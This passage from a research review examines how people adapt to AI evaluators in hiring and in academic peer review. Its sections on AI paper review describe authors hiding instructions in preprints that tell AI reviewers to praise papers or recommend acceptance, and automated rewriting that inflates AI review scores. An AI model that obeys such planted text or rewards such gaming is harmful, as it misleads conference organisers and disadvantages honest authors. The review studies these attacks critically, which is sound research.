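In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) examined whether the letters had also predicted good work. They had a language model grade applications for coding jobs on the same platform using nine criteria, with most of the weight on how closely the application engaged with the job. Before language models were widely used, workers who spent longer on an application tended to write a better one and were more likely to complete the job if hired. An application that was one standard deviation better then helped a worker's chances of being hired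 as much as lowering the asking price by about $26. For applications sent after late March 2024, the equivalent reduction was about $15, and better applications no longer predicted that the worker would complete the job.

They then estimated how hiring would change if written applications carried no information. They assumed that able workers find it easier to write good applications, and inferred each worker's ability from the effort they put in and the price they asked. Without that information, employers in the model hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tend to ask for more money, so they lose out when employers choose mainly on price. Average wages fall by 5%, and the share of jobs filled falls by 1.5%.

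These results come from a simulation based on data from before language models, not from observed changes in who got work. The simulated change is also larger than what had happened by September 2023, when the link between tailoring and callbacks was still about half as strong as before. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages in the first months, but who gets hired could still have changed, because the same number of jobs can go to different people. Reputation scores may not make up for the information lost from applications. In Galdin and Silbert's model, everything employers can observe about workers apart from their applications and prices explains only about 3% of the differences in ability.

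### AI scores and later employment

The best evidence in favour of AI assessment comes from *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment led by researchers at Monash University. The researchers advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States in 2024 and received 3,296 applications. They invited most applicants to record answers to five standard questions on a commercial interview platform. The platform's AI tool scored the transcripts of 1,019 interviews, and experienced recruiters scored the same interviews from the recordings. A year later, the researchers found about 80% of the applicants on LinkedIn.

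The table shows how much more likely each outcome was for applicants whose score was one standard deviation higher, in percentage points.

| Outcome after a year | AI score | Recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| Employed (among those previously unemployed) | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| Senior job title | 6.1 | −1.2 |

The AI score is a statistically significant predictor of all three outcomes, while the recruiters' score is significant only for the first. When the researchers put both scores into one calculation, the AI score kept almost all of its power to predict a new job, while the recruiters' score lost most of its own. The evidence that the AI did better is only moderately strong for the first two outcomes, where the difference between the scores is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The evidence is stronger for seniority, which was not in the original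 plan. Neither score predicts an individual's outcome well. The AI score explains about 2% of the variation in who found a new job or role, and the recruiters' score explains 0.6%.

Avery, Ip and colleagues suggest some reasons why the recruiters did worse. Recruiters who liked an applicant's first answer tended to give high marks to the other four, so the later questions added little information. Their scores also drifted over the day and became less predictive later on. These problems are a good reason not to treat human judgement as the correct answer when testing an AI evaluator. The results don't directly conflict with the University of Georgia findings, because the studies measured different things. A tool can fail to penalise exaggeration and still predict better than people who notice it but judge inconsistently in other ways.

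Whether the score would stay accurate as people adapt depends partly on what these applicants knew and how much time they had to prepare. They were applying for advertised jobs, so they had a clear reason to do well. They had only a minute to practise each question before recording an answer of up to two minutes. But the questions were of a familiar type, such as describing a time they had to change course during an assignment, and applicants can prepare examples for these long in advance. The platform had already hosted more than 70 million interviews, so some of them had probably used it before. The result is therefore more informative than a test on people who had never faced an AI evaluator, though the applicants did not know how the tool calculated scores.

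The experiment could test this more directly. The researchers randomly told about half of those invited to a recorded interview that an AI would assess them, and the other half that the hiring team would. But both the AI and the recruiters scored every completed interview. If people who expect an AI give less informative answers, the AI score should predict employment less well in that group. The paper combines the two groups, which could hide such a difference. For example, the overall figure of 7.2 points for a new job could be an average of 10 points among people who expected a human and 4.4 among those who expected an AI.

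Many applicants dropped out when asked to record an interview. In a comparison group that only had to confirm their interest, 85% did so, and 68% of those invited to a live online interview took part, but only 40% completed a recorded interview. Completion was a further 3 percentage points lower when AI assessment was mentioned, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.170). Strong applicants also dropped out. Among those whose résumés scored in the top tenth, 92% of the comparison group confirmed their interest, but only 44% of those asked to record an interview completed it. In a separate experiment with 606 people, participants considered recorded interviews less fair than live ones and thought employers invited more applicants to them. Even if an evaluator accurately assesses the applicants who stay, it can leave the employer with a weaker choice of candidates.

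Finding a job is also an imperfect measure of job performance. Most Fortune 100 companies use the same AI tool, and other employers use similar ones. An applicant who has learned to give answers that these tools score highly may get a high score in the experiment and a job elsewhere for the same reason. To rule this out, researchers would need to know how well people performed once hired, which LinkedIn profiles don't show.

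## Authors whose papers are reviewed by AI

Employers can eventually see how well their hires do their jobs, but science has no comparably quick way to check whether a paper deserved publication. Conferences and journals rely on peer review, in which other researchers read a submission, criticise it and often score it. In AI research, submissions have grown much faster than the supply of qualified reviewers, so some organisers have started to use language models as reviewers. Many human reviewers also use them unofficially. Acceptance at a leading AI conference can change a career, so both practices give authors a reason to write for a machine as well as for their colleagues.

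*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 230 publications and official records on how authors, reviewers and conferences respond to one another's use of AI. It reports plenty of evidence that AI reviewing happens on a large scale and that hidden text or rewording can sway the reviews, but far less evidence about how authors behave after a conference changes its rules.

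### The AAAI-26 pilot

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received more than 30,000 initial submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as a year earlier. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers added an AI reviewer. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews.

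The system used GPT-5, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. It examined each paper in five stages: the problem and main claims, the presentation, the experiments, the correctness of the mathematics and the importance of the work. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related research. It then criticised and revised its own draft. The batch took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper. The reviews contained no score or recommendation, and AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) says that people make all decisions.

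The organisers then surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 points higher for raising points they had not considered. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Participation was voluntary. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, so the overall averages partly compare different groups. However, both groups favoured the AI reviews when analysed separately, and authors did so more strongly than committee members.

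Authors had limited opportunity to prepare for the AI reviewer. AAAI (2025) announced the pilot in May, about three months before reviewing began, so authors could know that a language model would read their papers. But they could not try drafts on the system, and they first saw its review after submitting. The organisers also kept the exact prompts secret to make it harder to tailor papers to them. Authors could still use a review from a public chatbot as a stand-in.

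Authors also had little to gain from adapting their papers to the AI review, since only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said it had changed their view of the paper. The pilot measured what people thought of the reviews, not whether authors had written differently because of them.

### Reviewers who use AI unofficially

At ICLR, another leading AI conference, authors had a stronger incentive to adapt to AI reviewers, although the organisers had not assigned one. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports an analysis that classified 21% of the reviews for the 2026 conference as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI in more than half. A similar test on reviews from 2022 classified nearly all as human, so false alarms about purely human writing seem rare. However, Wang and colleagues cite research in which commercial detectors classified some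 reviews as fully AI-generated when AI had only polished them.

Unlike the AAAI reviews, these reviews included scores. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) used the same classification and found that 8,015 of the 19,490 papers under review (41%) had at least one AI-generated review and at least one other review. An author therefore had good reason to expect that a language model might help decide the result.

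AI reviews may already affect which papers are accepted. Wang and colleagues describe a study of ICLR 2024 in which papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one. The researchers inferred AI use from the text of the reviews, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that assigned AI reviews at random.

### Tests on papers written for human readers

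Developers often validate an AI reviewer by comparing its scores with those that people gave the same papers. Baumann and colleagues ran AI reviewers on 60 ICLR papers and found that the AI scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with human scores, but 0.49 with one another. Human scores are a poor standard, though, because experiments at NeurIPS, another large AI conference, showed that different reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Low agreement therefore does not prove that the AI is wrong, and high agreement could mean that it has copied people's biases.

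Another method is to have readers rate the reviews, as AAAI did. Wang and colleagues describe a more demanding version in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human review, but its individual criticisms were less often correct. Readers can also miss the same errors that the review missed.

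Planted errors avoid this problem because the tester knows where they are. Biswas and colleagues had a language model insert 783 errors into copies of 120 papers from the previous AAAI conference. They compared the AAAI system with a single prompt asking for a review, and used another model to judge which reviews identified the error.

| Where the error was | Found with a single prompt | Found by the AAAI system |
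|---|---|---|
| Problem and main claims | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Experiments | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Importance | 26% | 45% |
| All errors | 43% | 64% |

A reviewer can mention an error without lowering its opinion of the paper. In another experiment that Wang and colleagues describe, Dycke and Gurevych made 391 edits that broke an essential link in a paper's reasoning and 540 that left the reasoning intact. The AI reviewers they tested did not give significantly different scores to the two groups. The AAAI test could not reveal this weakness because its reviews had no scores.

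These papers were mostly written for human readers. The model that planted the errors did not disguise them, because it was not trying to get a paper accepted. Like the results of any held-out test, the detection rates therefore describe performance when authors have no reason to adapt.

### Hidden instructions in 18 preprints

In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that some authors had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in preprints, the versions of papers that researchers post online themselves. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for more and identified 18 such papers on the preprint site arXiv. These authors hid text just as the job applicants did in their résumés. Ten papers contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained detailed instructions on which strengths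 to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention.

This is direct evidence of attempts to influence AI reviewers, but it does not show how common they are. Lin searched for particular phrases, and authors could have submitted a version with hidden instructions and removed them before posting the paper publicly. The same searches found nothing on four other preprint sites. Lin also found near-identical wording across several papers, which suggests that authors copied the idea from one another.

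Nobody has shown that any of the 18 papers benefited. In one experiment that Lin cites, hidden instructions raised the average AI rating from 5.34 to 7.99, but Wang and colleagues report that some models are much more resistant than others. The hidden instructions had no effect when Lin explicitly asked a model for critical comments.

One author said they would withdraw their paper. Another defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break a ban on AI. Lin finds this unconvincing, because a trap would work just as well with an instruction that did not favour the author, such as asking for a review of a different paper.

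### Raising scores by rewriting

Conferences can ban hidden instructions and screen for them, but many allow authors to improve their prose with AI. Baumann and colleagues tested how much this could raise the scores given by AI reviewers. They gave a language model each of the 60 papers in their study with an AI review of it and asked for a rewritten version, and the model did no new experiments. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. One of the four instructions told the model to manipulate the reviewer directly, but scores also rose with the others. The newer of the two rewriting models, GPT-5.4, raised scores more, so progress in AI can help authors who want to game a reviewer as well as developers who want to make it more robust.

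Most of the changes were stylistic, but some rewritten papers added interpretations that the experiments did not support. "Rewriting without new science" therefore sometimes changed the scientific claims.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, made a much smaller change. They reworded only the abstract, about 3.5% of the text, in 80 papers that conferences had rejected. They produced three versions of each abstract using different approaches, one of which was allowed to exaggerate the paper's contribution. A version succeeded if it raised the average score from eight AI reviews by a statistically significant amount. The best of the three versions succeeded for about 38% of papers. Chance alone would produce a success for about 5% of papers with one version and up to 14% with the best of three, so most of the effect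 is probably real.

For papers on which the method succeeded, ratings rose by an average of 1.31 points with one AI reviewer and 0.88 with another. If the other papers' ratings did not change, the average gain over all papers would be roughly 0.3 to 0.5 points, similar to the 0.45 that Baumann and colleagues found.

Li and colleagues also tested their most successful approach on 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*, where the abstract is a smaller part of the text. It succeeded on four papers with one AI reviewer and on one paper with the other, which could easily be chance. In the main experiment, abstracts written to raise one model's scores often raised other models' scores too, though less reliably. Keeping a reviewer's prompts secret, as AAAI did, therefore gives only partial protection.

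### Revising a paper repeatedly against AI feedback

An author who can consult an AI reviewer many times can keep whatever raises the score and discard the rest. Li and colleagues' software works this way, and more attempts can raise the score further. For one paper on which it had failed to find a significant improvement, giving it about 17 times as much computing raised the rating by roughly another point. Authors who can afford more attempts may therefore have an advantage.

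In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which whole papers were revised repeatedly while the evidence stayed fixed. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and some criticisms became milder or disappeared, although the limitations they referred to had not changed. The survey also covers *Review Arcade*, which found that repeated revision did not consistently lead to better reviews, and *LLM-REVal*, which found that AI feedback also led to genuine corrections.

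In all these experiments, researchers arranged the revisions and set up the AI reviewers, and no author's career depended on the result. The best evidence about real authors comes from a randomised experiment with 31,020 preprints, also described by Wang and colleagues. Sending authors AI feedback increased the share of papers revised within a month by 12.55% relative to a comparison group. Authors clearly act on AI comments, but this feedback had no influence on publication, and we cannot tell from the revision rate whether they corrected mistakes, explained themselves better or just followed the AI's preferences.

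### When a higher score is deserved

A rewritten paper may get a higher score because it is easier to understand. This need not be a mistake, since conferences usually ask reviewers to judge presentation, and a clear explanation can also help them see that a method is sound. Wang and colleagues mention a system called APRES that revised the presentation of papers but kept their core scientific content, and experts often preferred the revised versions. As with preparation for school tests, whether a revision counts as gaming or improvement depends on what the score should measure.

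Baumann and colleagues reply that their rewriting was fully automatic and aimed at the AI reviewer's preferences. They also found that the rewritten papers became more alike, which could be a loss to science even if each one was easier to read.

Li and colleagues have more specific evidence that clarity does not explain the gains. Scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, although the experiments had not changed. The new abstracts were no more fluent than the old ones, and those from the most successful approach were slightly less fluent. Simple polishing is therefore an unlikely explanation, but they measured fluency by how predictable the words were to an older language model, and a less predictable abstract can still tell the reader more. A more cautious abstract might also deserve a higher soundness score if the original had claimed too much.

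A stronger test would give the original and rewritten versions to experts who did not know which was which. Some could answer questions about the method, to show whether the new version was easier to understand, while others scored how well the evidence supported the claims. The higher AI scores would be justified if understanding improved and the experts' scores rose as much as the AI's, but not if only the AI's scores rose.

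A second test could use pairs of papers that differ only in one serious, planted error. Researchers would rewrite both papers and have an AI review them. Clearer writing should make the error easier to find, so the gap between the sound paper and the flawed one should stay the same or grow. If the gap shrank, the rewriting would have hidden a real difference.

When a conference has a fixed number of places, the differences between papers' scores matter more than the average score. If every paper gained 0.45 points, the conference would accept the same papers. But in Li and colleagues' experiment, the papers with the lowest AI ratings gained most. Rewording succeeded for more than half of the papers that the AI had firmly rejected, with an average gain of at least 1.25 points, and for fewer than 30% of borderline papers, with a gain of about 0.75. If ratings stayed the same where rewording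 failed, the average gap between the two groups would shrink by about 0.4 points. Some of this may be due to chance, because papers with unusually low first ratings tend to do better when rated again.

### Conference rules and authors' responses

Conferences have different rules on how reviewers may use AI. NeurIPS 2025 prohibited reviewers from sharing submissions with language models, and CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference, banned AI-written reviews. ICLR 2026 allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. ICML 2026 let authors choose between barring their reviewers from using AI and allowing them to use it to understand papers and polish reviews.

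There is more agreement about hidden instructions, which CVPR, ICLR and ICML all treat as misconduct. An author who uses them risks rejection without review. But ICML explicitly allows authors to write with AI, and Baumann and colleagues argue that their kind of rewriting breaks no current conference rule. ICML 2026 also offered authors AI feedback from a Google tool before the deadline. The rules therefore give authors who want a better AI score a reason to reword their papers instead of hiding text in them, and rewording is much harder to distinguish from honest editing.

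ICML also used hidden text to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. It marked the files it sent them so that any review written by a language model would contain a recognisable trace. According to Baumann and colleagues, the organisers flagged about 1% of all reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, as a penalty. Reviewers who know about the marks could remove them or use a different tool next time. Wang and colleagues consider such evasion plausible but found little direct evidence of it in real reviewing.

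The evidence about authors is equally thin. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which AI-assisted writing grew at a similar rate in journals with and without AI policies. The policies may have had little effect, but critics point out that the comparison did not establish when each journal adopted its policy or what the trend had been before. It also measured how much authors used AI, not whether they were writing for an AI reviewer.

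Two experiments in 2026 test the reviews more carefully. NeurIPS randomly assigns reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help, and senior committee members then rate the reviews without knowing how each was written. EMNLP, a language-technology conference, shows authors an AI review only after they have responded to the human reviews, and does not use it in the decision. Both experiments should show how good the reviews are, but neither is designed to measure how authors would write if an AI reviewer's opinion regularly affected acceptance.

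AAAI's 2027 conference could provide some of that evidence. Its call for papers includes a section on AI-assisted review, and many authors have now seen what the 2026 system criticised in their work. Researchers could check whether submissions have changed in the ways that the 2026 reviews encouraged. They would also need to compare AAAI submissions with those to a similar conference without AI reviews, because authors everywhere are using AI more in their writing.

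## Tests in which nobody's outcome is at stake

Conference organisers can see how authors adapt to an AI reviewer only once its reviews affect decisions. Before launch, developers mostly rely on tests in which the people scored have nothing to gain or lose. These tests are quick and cheap, and they harm nobody if the system does badly. But they either leave adaptation out or depend on assumptions about how people will adapt.

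### Held-out tests, back-tests and shadow runs

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) uses "natural action" for what a person does when no decision depends on it. For a borrower, this might be the number of accounts they would open if no lender were counting. A held-out test measures how well a rule works on natural actions. A back-test does too, and it also gives some idea of ordinary drift if the developer uses earlier cases to predict later ones. Past cases can contain adaptation to an older rule, though, as the résumés from 2019 with hidden keywords did.

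After launch, the measured accuracy still applies to people who don't adapt. Suppose a rule is right about 90% of the test cases and 30% of people adapt. If the other 70% resemble the test cases, the rule's overall accuracy will be between about 63%, if it misjudges everyone who adapts, and 93%, if it judges them all correctly. But the people who don't adapt are often the easy cases, because those near the cut-off, who were already the hardest to judge, have the most reason to adapt.

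A shadow run uses live cases instead of old records, so it is good at finding faults in data entry and software. A bank that runs a new score alongside its existing one might discover that one branch enters monthly incomes and another yearly ones, or that the system fails when a field is empty. The bank can also count how many current decisions the new score would reverse. But since the score affects nobody, extending the run from one month to twelve provides no more evidence about how people would adapt to it.

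Detailed logs can make such a run look more conclusive than it is. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with self-driving cars. Companies testing them in California had to report how far the cars drove and how often the automated system disengaged. The reports were useful for monitoring but could not show whose system was safest, because companies chose different vehicles, routes and conditions. Lin and colleagues recommend that evaluators state what they want to claim, and what data would support it, before interpreting the records. For an AI evaluator, that statement should include whether the people in the data had anything to gain from a better score.

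### Expert attack exercises

Developers can also ask experts to try to fool the system. *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) describes an early exercise of this kind with e-rater, which scores essays for the American testing company ETS. Writing specialists, linguists, language testing experts and software experts wrote essays to challenge the program, according to a bibliography from NCTE, an association of English teachers. The exercise showed how e-rater could misjudge essays if it were the only scorer in an important exam. In a later chapter with the same title, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report that newer versions flag the kinds of essays that had caused problems.

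A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and repeating it on the next version shows whether the developers have fixed it. An exercise that finds no weakness proves much less, because a few dozen experts have a few days, while hundreds of thousands of candidates may have years and can share whatever works. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) write that developers "almost certainly will not think of everything", and expect to rely partly on the wider writing community to find weaknesses. Such an exercise also cannot show how many people would use a trick, since an expert may find one that no candidate would think of.

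Expert exercises are hard to repeat in the same way on different systems, while automatic attacks make comparison easier. Cahill and colleagues, for example, discuss the BABEL Generator, which turns a list of keywords into an essay intended to fool scoring software. But these attacks can go out of date when the technology changes. Ravindran and Choi (2025), who work at ETS, note that scorers built on language models agree with human markers better than older systems did, but that their resistance to essays written to inflate the score remains poorly understood. If one of these newer scorers resists the tricks that fooled older software, that is only weak evidence that it will resist others.

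### Stress curves

A stress curve shows how accuracy changes as people become able to change their features more. The idea comes from computer security, where Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, argue that developers of systems such as spam filters should measure at the design stage how performance falls under attack. *Wild Patterns* (2017) calls the resulting graph a security evaluation curve. To draw one for an AI evaluator, the developer

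1. chooses the largest change that a person can make;
2. moves the features of each simulated person within that limit, in whatever way helps them most;
3. recalculates accuracy, then repeats the process with a higher limit.

The main result is the amount of movement at which accuracy drops below the level the operator requires.

Suppose a college wants to admit people to a training course if they score at least 60 out of 100 on an online test. It has records of 1,000 people who took the test when everyone got a place, so it knows which of them completed the course.

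| Score | Completed the course | Did not complete it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 or more | 360 | 40 |
| 55–59 | 40 | 60 |
| 50–54 | 25 | 75 |
| 45–49 | 15 | 85 |
| Below 45 | 20 | 280 |

If we count those who completed the course as qualified, a cut-off of 60 classifies 860 of the 1,000 people correctly. That is 86%, above the 80% the college requires. The next table shows what happens if people can raise their scores without becoming more likely to complete the course.

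| Largest rise in score | Accuracy if everyone who can reach 60 does so | Accuracy if only unqualified people do so |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 84% | 80% |
| 10 | 79% | 72.5% |
| 15 | 72% | 64% |

If everyone's score rises, some of the people newly accepted are qualified applicants whom the rule would have wrongly rejected, which offsets part of the loss of accuracy. With scores spread evenly within each band, accuracy first drops below 80% at a rise of 10 points if everyone's score rises, and at 6 points if only unqualified applicants' scores do. A developer who wants a worst case can therefore use the right-hand column.

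Even that column is a worst case only if the simulated movements include the real ones. Applicants may move in the wrong direction, like those who played down their intuition because they expected an AI to value analysis. Suppose 80 accepted people scored between 60 and 64, and 64 of those 80 were qualified. If the qualified people in this group misjudge what the test rewards and lose 5 points, while unqualified people gain 5, accuracy is 73.6% instead of 80%. If somebody sells the answers, people could gain 30 points, more than the table covers. The calculation also leaves out people who apply only because they have heard the test is easy to beat.

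The developer also has to estimate how many points people will add to their scores. If a place is worth $75 to each applicant and each extra point costs $10 in time and coaching, nobody will add more than 7 points, and accuracy will be at least 77% under the table's assumptions. If each point costs $7 instead, applicants may add up to 10 points, and the minimum accuracy falls to 72.5%.

When a score depends on several features, people will choose the combination of changes that raises it most for the money they spend. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) shows how to calculate the largest possible gain when the score is a weighted sum. Suppose two features have weights of 3 and 4, and a person can afford a total change of 2, measured as straight-line distance. The largest gain is 2 × √(3² + 4²) = 10 points. If the second feature becomes twice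 as costly to change, the largest gain falls to 2 × √(3² + (4/2)²), or about 7.2 points.

For any two different sets of these relative costs, however similar, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld construct a population in which a rule that is perfect under one set does no better than chance under the other. They chose the population to make the error as damaging as possible, so the result isn't a forecast for ordinary applicants. Their remedy is to prepare for the worst cost in a range, which still works if costs change over time but stay within that range.

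People may also know less about the rule than the simulation assumes. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) suggests a second version of the test for this case. The developer builds a substitute rule from similar data, finds changes that would pass the substitute, and tries them on the real rule. This version represents applicants who have studied comparable decisions but have not seen the formula.

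Assuming a lot of movement and setting a strict cut-off can also cause errors. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, use the term "over-defense" for protection against changes that people never make. If the college raises its cut-off to 65 because it expects everyone to gain 5 points, and nobody does, it rejects everyone who scores between 60 and 64, of whom 64 are qualified and 16 are not. Accuracy falls from 86% to 81.2%. In the opposite failure, "under-defense", people move further than the model predicts. Lv and colleagues trace both failures to common psychological biases. Some applicants who could pass give up because the effort seems greater than the reward, while others are so afraid of rejection that they do more than they need to.

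### Asking people how they would respond

A survey can replace some of these assumptions with people's answers. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, asked 100 Americans to advise a relative on how to divide ten hours between parts of a college application, such as the résumé and the cover letter. A bar chart showed how much weight an AI system gave to each part.

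When the weights were similar, 35 of 52 people found the best way to divide the time, but only 6 of 48 did when the weights differed. With four parts of unequal weight, people spent on average about four hours too few on the most important part, and 18 of 24 spent time on a LinkedIn profile even though any time spent on it was wasted. A model that assumes people respond perfectly would therefore have been wrong about most people in the harder versions, even though those people could see the exact weights.

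Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that an institution can do worse when people misunderstand its rule than when they game it perfectly. This can happen, for example, if qualified applicants stop just short of the cut-off more often than unqualified ones.

The participants received the same hourly rate whether or not they answered well, and real applicants might think harder or pay for advice. Surveys are probably more useful for collecting ideas than for measuring amounts. The Kenyan survey, for example, produced poor cost estimates but revealed an unexpected trick.

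### Language models as simulated applicants

Language models can answer thousands of such questions in place of people. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) compared responses guided by language models with those predicted by the standard theory, strategic classification. They simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings. In one version, each person made the change the theory predicts. In the others, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 advised each person on how to divide effort between features, and the person followed the advice exactly. The models never saw the rule. The table shows the average rise in people's scores, which run from 0 to 1.

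| Setting | Theory | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

The averages are fairly close in most settings, but the models usually spread effort more evenly. In hiring, the theoretical response put almost all effort into computer skills, while GPT-4o recommended slightly more effort on education than on computer skills.

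Loan approval is the clear exception. The theoretical response there was mainly to take out more property loans, and even to lower monthly income a little, because the fitted rule happened to reward these changes. GPT-5 couldn't see the rule, so it couldn't exploit these quirks. It sensibly recommended reducing debt and card balances and earning more, which barely raised the score. When Xie and colleagues used a more complex model as the standard for who would really repay, GPT-5's advice improved people's qualifications by 0.092, compared with 0.025 for the theoretical response. A developer who tested only the theoretical response would have prepared for gaming, even though people who followed GPT-5's advice would mostly have improved their qualifications.

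Xie and colleagues did not compare either version with real applicants, and they leave this to future research. Where the averages agree, we learn only that two simulations give similar results. The comparison is more directly relevant to people who follow a chatbot's advice, although later models may advise them differently.

Studies that do compare language models with people give mixed results. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. In one comparison of 156 psychology and management studies, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human studies had found none, and tended to exaggerate effect sizes. A developer who trusted such a simulation could easily end up defending against adaptation that never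 happens.

Accuracy also depends on which individuals move, as the two columns for the training course show. Language models seem weaker at predicting this. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), simulated players matched the overall pattern of cooperation in human groups, but not how individuals reacted to their neighbours. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gave models detailed information about particular people and found an average correlation of only 0.20 between the models' answers and those people's answers. Newer models may not solve this problem. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes research in which models became more deterministic as they became more capable, which would make them less like a varied population.

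Hullman and colleagues consider uncorrected simulations suitable for exploration, such as finding flaws in a planned experiment. For firmer conclusions, they recommend combining simulated answers with a sample of human ones. Suppose 10,000 simulated applicants raise their scores by an average of 12 points. The researchers also simulate 200 real people, whose scores rise by an average of 11 points in the simulation but 6 in reality. They subtract the 5-point difference from 12 and estimate a rise of 7 points. This correction removes the model's average error if the 200 people are representative. But if those people had no reason to want a high score, the corrected estimate also describes people without such a reason.

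### Reviewing each feature

A feature review needs no simulation. For each feature in the rule, reviewers ask how hard or expensive it would be for someone to change it, and whether changing it would also change the outcome. A rented card account is cheap to add and doesn't make anyone more likely to repay, so reviewers should have caught it. Reviewers also need to consider everyone who handles the data, because a figure that a customer can't easily change may take a loan officer only a few seconds to change.

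Whether a feature causes an outcome and whether people can fake it are separate questions. Hours of study may well cause better exam results, but anyone can exaggerate them on a form. A person's age is hard to fake if the operator checks a passport, but it may predict an outcome without causing it.

The developer can respond to the review by keeping only features that are hard to fake. This limits what people can gain by gaming the rule, including through tricks the reviewers have not thought of. It also makes the rule safer to publish and brings the held-out result closer to what will happen after launch. The developer does not have to predict how many people will try to game it or how good they will be at it.

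Leaving out easily changed features may discard useful information. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested a related restriction in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They compared models that used every feature with models that used only features likely to cause the outcome, on 16 tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. The models with every feature were more accurate on all 16 tasks, both in the setting where they were trained and in new ones.

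*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that Nastl and Hardt did not check whether the causal features kept the same relation to the outcome across settings. Models given every feature could also draw on other features that happened to be stable. Also, nobody in the new settings was trying to game the models. A feature can work equally well in ten regions and become useless in all of them once people learn to fake it. Nastl and Hardt's study is therefore good evidence of what developers lose by discarding features, but it does not show how much protection against gaming this gives them.

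Frankel and Kartik argue for keeping a manipulable feature but giving it less weight. In their model, people raise the feature in proportion to its weight, and some are better at this than others. Suppose natural actions and gaming ability are unrelated, both have a variance of 1, and the rule is meant to estimate the natural action. With a weight of b, the average squared error after people respond is (1 − b)² + b⁴. The first term is the error from underusing the feature, and the second is the error from differences in gaming.

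| Weight on the feature | Error on old records | Error after people respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best on old records) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.68 (stable under retraining) | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 (best after people respond) | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 0 (feature discarded) | 1 | 1 |

Discarding the feature is as bad here as trusting it completely. The best weight is 0.59, but retraining on data collected while that weight is in use would raise it to about 0.74, because the low weight has reduced gaming. This would undo some of the benefit. To choose the right weight, the operator also needs to know how much people differ in their ability to game the rule, which cannot be learned from their natural actions. Discarding the feature makes more sense when that is unknown and the feature adds little, or when one successful trick could do serious harm.

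### When a held-out result is still a fair forecast

A good held-out result can still be a fair forecast if few people have both a reason and a way to change the features the rule uses. Suppose a place on the training course is worth less than $10 and each extra point costs $10. Nobody would pay for even one point, so the 86% should hold for similar applicants. The forecast can also hold with larger rewards if the features are hard enough to change, for example when a lender relies on several years of verified repayments. But they have to be hard to change even for the people who can change them most easily, not just for the average applicant.

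A rule that people do not know can have a similar effect. In Nairobi, while participants could not see the formula, the standard rule's error was only slightly higher than in the test on ordinary weeks. This is the least dependable of the three conditions, because people may learn from past decisions, and secrecy can backfire when they do. In the model of Shao and colleagues, people who misjudge what will pass may change their features even when no change they could make would help them, which makes it harder for the operator to learn a good rule from the results.

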